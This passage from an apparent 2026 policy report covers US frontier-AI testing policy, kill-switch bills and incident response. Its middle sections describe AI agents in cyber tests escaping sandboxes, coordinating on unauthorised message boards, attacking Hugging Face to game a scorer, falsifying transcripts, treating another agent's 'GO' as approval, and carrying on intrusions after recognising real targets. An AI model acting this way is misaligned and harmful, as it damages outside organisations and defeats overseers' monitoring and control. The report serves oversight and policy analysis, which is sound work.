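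Officials could know what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a bank's network, without being able to predict whether it would stop when told to. The White House recommended nothing on human oversight of AI or on shutting systems down, and it asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator. It also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which would probably end the incident reporting rules in California and New York.

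### Mythos and the postponed order

In April, Anthropic announced that it would limit access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

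The administration soon wanted a say in who else got Mythos, and it opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) noted that the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, was testing Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so restricting one company's model could no longer contain the problem. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI then signed agreements to let the government test their models. CAISI already had such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

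Witnesses had been warning senators about loss of control since 2023, but their warnings had not prompted a White House to act this quickly. The response to Mythos was probably faster partly because the evidence was easy to check. A software company that receives a report of a flaw can reproduce the break-in and see what it has to fix, but it has no comparable way to test a warning that people may one day lose control of a model.

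Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Trump said he worried that the order would weaken American companies' lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Because the industry releases new models every few months, a competitor could overtake a model during a 90-day wait.

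### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the period to 30 days. It gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI), 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold.
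2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building passes that threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

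Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which is usually before its public release. News reports often give the public release as the end point instead. Officials would therefore see a model before any outside customer does, though well after the developer's own staff have started using it.

Trump explicitly made participation voluntary. The testing section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer may decline to take part, or offer two days of access instead of thirty.

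The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies would coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they found and distribute patches. It directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The NSA's tests should be a better guide to danger than Biden's computation threshold, because they measure what a model can do. Keeping them secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass and avoids giving attackers a list of useful tasks. But the secrecy also means that developers cannot tell in advance whether the order covers their models, and outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold for coverage makes sense. The tests also measure only one kind of danger, and Trump's order has no equivalent of Biden's clause on evading human control. The Congressional Research Service,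 in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes getting models to follow human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from outside attack.

### A poor hacker that ignores instructions

Suppose two companies each finish a new AI agent. Model A is very good at hacking and almost always does what its user asks. Model B is poor at hacking, but in 4% of tasks it does something outside its instructions. The NSA's threshold is secret, so this example uses 70 on a scale of 100.

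| Step | Model A (scores 85, strays in 0.1% of tasks) | Model B (scores 30, strays in 4% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a designation | Developer may ask | Developer may ask, but has little reason to |
| NSA's decision | Covered | Not covered |
| Early government access | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None under the order |
| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together | Developer alone |
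| Clearinghouse | Can receive software flaws the model finds | Same, though the model finds few |
| Prosecution | Possible if a person uses the model to break into a computer | Same |

The benefits office buys Model B and gives it 500 tasks a day. The model strays from its instructions in about 20 of them, or 100 in a working week, sometimes by marking its own drafts as reviewed. The office has given it permission to edit those files, so it does not need to hack anything. The clearinghouse would not help, because the software has no flaw to patch, and a prosecutor would have nobody to charge.

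No step in the order would catch Model B, but two safeguards outside it might. CAISI could notice the behaviour if the developer had a testing agreement and the testers looked for it, and federal agencies are supposed to test high-impact AI before using it.

The administration could reasonably answer that the NSA has limited staff and should start with the models that can do the most damage to other people's computers. That is a good reason to test Model A first, but it does not address a Model C that scores 85 and also disobeys instructions in 4% of its tasks. Model C would be the most dangerous of the three. The NSA would designate it for its hacking ability, but the order does not require anyone to measure how often it disobeys. Testers might notice the disobedience and tell the developer, or they might record only the hacking score.

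### Senator Banks and AI that improves itself

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, a Republican who supported the order, raised the most persistent questions about this gap. On 13 May, before Trump signed the order, Banks wrote to five senior officials. In the letter, which his office published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he said there were "unresolved questions" about whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control. He asked how the government would test models for loss of control and for the ability to do AI research, and what would happen if a company refused to share a model "for financial or political reasons".

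Banks does not want to slow AI development. He thinks the most meaningful threshold may be an AI system that makes new discoveries in AI better than people do, since it could help build still more capable systems. He wants America to cross that threshold before China. I. J. Good made a similar argument in the 1960s, and he also wanted to see the machine built.

After the order came out, Banks wrote again. Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that he praised the order but urged agencies to use any voluntary testing to consider the possibility that AI might become able to improve itself without human intervention. Testers can already study part of this, for example by asking a model to make a small AI system train faster and comparing its result with an expert's. A cyber benchmark would be a rough substitute, because hacking and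 AI research both depend on programming, but a model could be much better at one than the other.

A test 30 days before release may come too late, because a company can use a new model to help build the next one for months before releasing it. Banks raised this problem in a third letter on 5 August, after unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. In *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he quoted the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, which calls models known only to a company's staff "undisclosed models" and argues that existing policy does not address them. He asked the Treasury how it would close that loophole and how developers planned to contain such systems as they improved.

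### How voluntary it was

Within weeks of signing the order, the administration showed that it could restrict models without a licensing system. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Bessent about a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Anthropic disputed the controls but, according to Fortune (2026), had no choice but to take both models offline. The company strengthened their security with the government's help before offering them again.

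Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It described this as a short-term step, according to The National (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the limited preview.

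The GPT-5.6 case is the best evidence for the administration's approach. Officials got a delay, more tests and direct access to the engineers in under two weeks, without a statute or a lawsuit. Trump kept the scheme voluntary mainly out of concern that burdensome rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Compulsory licensing would also normally need a law from Congress. But Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand reports, so Trump may have had more power over developers than he used.

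But OpenAI knew what had just happened to Anthropic. A company that may lose its foreign customers if it declines a test is not entirely free to decline. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the order's provision on choosing partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a reasonable fear.

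Other critics wanted binding rules. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the order "a rehash" of Biden's policy and earlier bills in *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026). Amodei proposed compulsory third-party testing for risks including loss of control and self-improvement, with governments able to block dangerous releases. OpenAI asked for compulsory tests by CAISI, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that such rules would also favour large companies that can afford the reviews.

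A law could partly satisfy both sets of critics by requiring tests while limiting how long officials may take and giving companies a right to appeal. Under the order, officials can't require a test, and a company that falls out of favour has little protection when officials use other powers against it.

### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the order's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to MeriTalk. It deals with a version of the argument's fourth premise, that AI produces more than people can review. Models like Mythos can generate reports of software flaws much faster than programmers can read them. Some reports are wrong, and many describe the same flaw. Gold Eagle is supposed to check the reports, remove duplicates and help organisations decide what to fix first.

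Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* relayed a CNBC report that Gold Eagle might also let the White House decide which organisations got early access to new models. This would have tied the clearinghouse to the testing framework and let officials veto a company's first customers. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said testing was voluntary.

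In August, CISA published a fact sheet that narrowed Gold Eagle to a sorting layer for an existing reporting system at Carnegie Mellon University (Faegre Drinker, *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back*, 2026). On the public evidence, Gold Eagle neither replaced the testing framework nor took control of access to models.

Security experts quoted by Cybersecurity Dive saw some value in a government service that tells hospitals and utilities which patches matter most, but they doubted that the university team had enough analysts and thought the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead the work. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Even if Gold Eagle solves these problems, it will not make any AI model easier to control, because it repairs only the software that AI attacks.

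### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not publish it. On 4 August officials showed it to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google also attended. Attending the briefing did not commit a company to submit a model, and the administration did not publicly name any that had agreed to do so.

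Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that a covered model must be closed-source, meaning the developer keeps the weights private, and must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release. Testing those versions makes the results more relevant to customers but does not cover the earlier versions, which staff use inside the company.

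Excluding open models is hard to justify as a matter of control. A developer can correct or withdraw a closed model after release, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models. The administration's defenders answer that many of the best open models are Chinese and that their developers would not volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. That does not explain why American open models are exempt. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that officials had told companies that they were considering including them.

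Smaller developers worried that a few large companies were privately shaping rules that would steer customers towards "government-approved" closed models, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Classifying the cyber tests is defensible, but the government could, without helping hackers, publish how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

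The government was also becoming less open about testing in general. In June, Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about the reported instruction in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). Without published results, a benefits office choosing between two AI agents could not use the government's tests of either.

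The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported the day before that companies were relying partly on memory because officials had not let them photograph the final text. People involved still did not know who in government would review a model or exactly which models the framework covered. One described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final text also had no process for publicly reporting harm a model caused before its release, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models had by then broken into several organisations.

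## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what the government could do about them

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a test of how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. By 13 July about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and its security staff did not notice until 19 July.

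### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", which is data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. At least some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another, which they had no permission to do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators came from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them access to the agents' transcripts.

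The agents quickly found a way to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But the published paper on ExploitGym says the scorer also checks whether an agent got its flag in the intended way, so the agents tried to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's own scorer apparently had no such check, and the flags the agents already had would have been enough to pass.

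Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models. OpenAI later added that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

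Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its chain of thought. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. It paused until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated that message as authorisation. Requiring an agent to get approval before it takes a risky step doesn't provide human oversight if another agent can give that approval.

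OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. An agent left the first such message on 12 May, during training, and in late May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The people who handled an outage on 5 July did not know how much this mattered. Fixing the flaws they had found also happened to erase the message board. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

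OpenAI already monitored the chains of thought of many of its agents, but not in this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so this result may overstate how well the monitoring works.

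Wijk and colleagues could not determine who at OpenAI had known what. Their review did not cover the earlier events in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. They spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals.

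### Break-ins at other organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

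In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of the systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

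The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Meta disclosed a similar case within days. A Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, but this was not confirmed until September. According to Mission Local, Reuters that month linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and the government was not notified until 84 days later.

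| Case | Access | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 30 July |
| Gemini model, three companies | May | – | – | September |
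| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. In Anthropic's case, at least twelve weeks passed between the earliest break-in and the company's review, and neither of the two victim organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

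Those delays matter more than the four days Anthropic took to notify people once it knew. If an agent changed a bank account number in a benefits system and nobody told the agency for 84 days, twelve weeks of payments could go to the wrong person. The agency would also have to work out which records to trust, and it might already have deleted the logs.

### Whom the companies had to tell

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The company did not yet know whose agents had attacked it when it published its account on 16 July. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosure posts mention notices to affected companies and software suppliers, but no report to a federal agency. The two developers may have told officials privately, since both had testing agreements with CAISI. No federal statute required developers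 to report that their agents had escaped a test.

California's SB 53 requires reports of some incidents, but Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says none of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases triggered the law.

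Only the law's deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. The clause has three conditions: the model deceived its developer, it did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and the risk of catastrophe is materially greater. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote that the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met all three. Writing in July, they noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

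Wijk and colleagues answered that question on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow testified. The agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsified passages. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that OpenAI ran, in a test of hacking rather than deception. These findings make the first two conditions much easier to meet. The catastrophic-risk condition is still debatable, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and a developer that believes this would have done better to file a report than to rely on the narrowest reading of the law.

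Californians might not learn of such a report anyway, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Officials may share the reports with the federal government. Confidentiality is reasonable while a flaw remains unpatched, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying.

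State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. It would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill and now wants SB 53 strengthened. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of unexpected dangerous abilities and failed safeguards even when nobody is hurt. A company could send a short notice first and the details after it had contained the problem. This seems like the right approach, because a short notice takes little work and officials can't ask useful questions about an incident they don't know about.

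### Faulty tests or unreliable models

On Stix and colleagues' scale, these cases are deviations, since the known damage is far below $1.4 billion. They also fall short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Still, for about eleven days OpenAI did not direct or correct hundreds of its own agents. It could have switched them off at any time but did not know it needed to, a problem with off switches that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1960. The agents' conduct was active loss of control on a small scale, and it lasted longer because people had not followed up on what they saw in May.

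Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give its models the right goals. Its models had instructions to break into a system and false information about where they were. A security professional given the same briefing might also attack the wrong computer. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked these attacks.

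That explanation accounts well for the first stage of each break-in, but it is less convincing for what Opus 4.7 did after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic says that in two of the four runs, the model assumed the real company must be part of the exercise, but it did not stop in any of them. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever it believed about its surroundings. Anthropic hopes that newer models behave better, since only the most recent one stopped unprompted, but it acknowledges that three different tests, with one model in each, are too few to establish a trend.

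A faulty test is a weaker explanation for the OpenAI case. The test was defective, with impossible tasks and no good way for agents to give up. But OpenAI had blocked internet access, and the agents got around the block. Several wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably out of bounds and did it anyway. OpenAI blames its training as well as its security, because cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that helped produce the model.

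In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to tamper with systems during ExploitGym. That is somewhat reassuring for ordinary users. If the same reduction applied to the July attack, the number of attackers would fall from 700 to about seven, but agents that share discoveries may need only one of them to succeed.

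Agents also cause damage in everyday work. *Signals in the Noise* describes an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was assigned a routine bug in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed a person for setting permissions incorrectly, much as Anthropic blamed its test environment. Both explanations can be true, and an employer who gives an agent access to live systems needs protection from both kinds of error.

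### What the experiments had established

The October 2026 evidence review by Uuk and colleagues gives a less alarming view of the danger. They divided active loss of control into eight properties a system might need, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. For each study of a property, three of the researchers independently judged whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote and combined the grades.

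None of the eight properties reached the top grade of "highly plausible". Six were "weakly plausible". Systems' ability to copy themselves was "speculative" because the evidence was mixed, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible". No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The sample produced no strong evidence even though Uuk and colleagues think it favours striking results, because researchers pay less attention to experiments that find nothing.

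The review's biggest gap was evidence from outside artificial experiments, and the 2026 incidents provide some. They particularly strengthen the case for reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. They provide less evidence of power-seeking. Some OpenAI agents did gather access and credentials for the group rather than for their own tasks, but they were apparently still trying to pass a test. Mythos 5's confusion about where it was fits the review's low grade for situational awareness, and also shows that a model can do harm without understanding its situation.

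Uuk and colleagues warn that their grades should not reassure readers about future systems. Weak evidence about the older models they covered does not rule out dangerous abilities in later ones. Realistic experiments on the most dangerous abilities might be irresponsible, so strong evidence may come only after an accident.

### Plans for an emergency

In two 2025 studies, RAND researchers began to plan for such accidents. According to Gruetzemacher's May 2026 paper, Somani and colleagues concentrated on preparing organisations and coordinating between them, while Boudreaux and colleagues argued that governments urgently needed response plans. Another RAND analyst, Vermeer, looked at ways to stop an AI system worldwide. These included shutting down the internet and detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude to disable electronics, which shows how few good options remain once a system has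 spread widely.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different responses to two kinds of catastrophe. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that engineers install in advance, like those that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. For a system that deliberately resists control, he recommends measures that officials authorise step by step, from isolating a few machines to cutting off networks and, in the worst case, electricity. In both cases, responders first contain the system and then remove the threat. The problem recurs if they lift the containment too early.

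His framework is for catastrophes, but OpenAI made that last mistake on a small scale in July. It closed the holes it had found and restarted its tests, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again. The attack also doesn't fit neatly into either of his types, because nobody had built the agents to resist control, yet they adapted to OpenAI's fixes. An automatic stop might therefore have to last until investigators knew why the agents had misbehaved, which would take much longer than the quick reset he has in mind.

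OpenAI has since adopted a manual circuit-breaker. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Uncertainty now leads to a pause, rather than to more testing as it did in May. But an attack that no monitor detects could still last for days, because the half-hour starts only when there is an alert.

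Gruetzemacher also wants governments to reduce the harm that drastic measures would cause, for example by stockpiling medicines and adding backup power, so that officials would be more willing to take those measures. A benefits agency could apply the idea cheaply by rehearsing a week of paying people by hand. Its director could then disconnect a suspect agent without first worrying that people would miss their rent.

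### What federal officials could order

The federal government has no general power to order a developer to shut down a misbehaving model. Bills such as the Kill Switch Act would create one. Existing powers suit other emergencies:

- **Computer-crime law.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who intentionally break into computers. Prosecutors can't charge an agent, and carelessness in running a test is normally not enough to convict its developer. The case would be stronger against a company that knew its agents were attacking someone and let them continue.
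- **Warrants.** In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers. Agents might use a similar warrant to clean up after an AI system, but they would need to know which machines to search.
- **Cybersecurity directives.** CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a dangerous system. It could protect a federal benefits office this way, but it could not give OpenAI the same order.
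- **Emergency powers.** The main law on economic emergencies covers threats that come largely from abroad. A president can also close communications facilities in wartime or under threat of war. It is unsettled whether that reaches an AI data centre.

In practice, officials would probably call the company. Developers cooperated when officials asked for changes to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 earlier in the summer, partly because they knew the government had other ways to act against them. But a call or a statutory shutdown order would not have stopped the July attack in time, because neither the government nor OpenAI's security staff knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Officials would have needed a monitor that flagged the agents' activity and a rule requiring someone to report it.

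The government is in a similarly weak position when it buys AI agents. Fortune (2026) noted after the attack that there were no clear rules on what safeguards governments need when they give agents access to sensitive military and intelligence systems. Trump's June memorandum orders defence and intelligence agencies to use controllable AI, but they still depend heavily on developers to tell them what went wrong in tests.

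Two federal investigations might reveal some of what the public accounts leave out. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, and on 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation.

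A Senate inquiry can publish what it learns but cannot fine anyone. The FTC can demand documents and act against unfair or deceptive conduct, and it often settles cases with orders that require outside security audits for as long as 20 years. It would have a stronger case against a company that misled customers about its security than against one that described its safeguards honestly before they failed. In the second case, the commission could still argue that exposing other businesses to the risk was unfair.

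Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI for key records but had little success by early September, according to Mission Local. The most useful records would be staff messages from between late May and 5 July. During that period, some staff had seen agents reach the internet, but the people about to restart the tests did not understand what that meant.

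## Bills before Congress, July to December 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a federal official order a company to shut down an AI model. Two months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning the most powerful systems. Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December.

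| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and main sponsors | H.R. 9917; Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | H.R. 9925; Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | S. 5493 and H.R. 10538; Sanders (I), Casar (D) |
| Coverage | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger developers | Superintelligence, plus a pause on other advanced AI, reportedly above 10^25 operations |
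| Main duties | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days | Publish safety plans, hire outside auditors, report incidents within 72 hours | Do not build superintelligence; get federal approval before releasing other advanced AI |
| Enforcing body | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
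| Maximum penalties | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order | $1 million a day; for defying an order, $10 million a day and up to 10 years in prison | "Corporate death penalty" and up to 20 years in prison |
| Effect on state law | Overrides only public-records laws that would expose companies' reports | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting | – |
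| Status in early December | House Homeland Security Committee | Two House committees; Trahan is revising it | Introduced |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), written by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that "no law guarantees" those companies can shut down a system that slips out of human control.

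The bill covers only systems that meet both a cost test and a revenue test. To meet the cost test, the computing used to develop a system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training a model with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, so the model would meet the test. If rental prices later fell by 30%, the same training would cost about $97 million. The model would then fail the test, though it would be no safer, unless DHS kept using the price from the time of training.

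The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If DHS applied the test to each model separately, the bill could not cover a model that went on sale in September 2026 until 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. This delay matters because people know least about how a model behaves when it is new. DHS could avoid the problem by counting all of a company's models as one technology. The bill also lets the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, change the definitions by rule.

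Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut down the whole system. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

DHS could issue an order once it found that one of these had happened:

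- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from whatever was monitoring it or could shut it down.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

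The secretary would first consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and logs, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

### The Hugging Face attack under the bill

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two obstacles, one of which is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a structured test of hacking ability.

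DHS could answer that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this because it requires a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was not controlled if its agents could leave it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers anything that starts in a planned test.

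The other obstacle is that the agents used an unreleased OpenAI model, which no outside customer could use and which had earned nothing. According to Roll Call, the attack also involved one of OpenAI's existing GPT models. DHS might have had a case based on that model, but it would have had to show that the existing model did something that counts as an incident.

Lieu and Moran had a good reason to exempt tests. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to find it, and they might test less if they had to tell the government each time they found some. Exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would still avoid discouraging tests. It would also remove one obstacle to covering the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests.

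Even if the bill had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had until 3 August, three weeks after the attack ended, to report it. Earlier reporting might have helped. If the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by mid-June, several weeks before the attack.

### Switching off a copy

A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but it may not be able to switch off a copy on someone else's. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, anyone with access to them could send the whole model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about two hours and 13 minutes.

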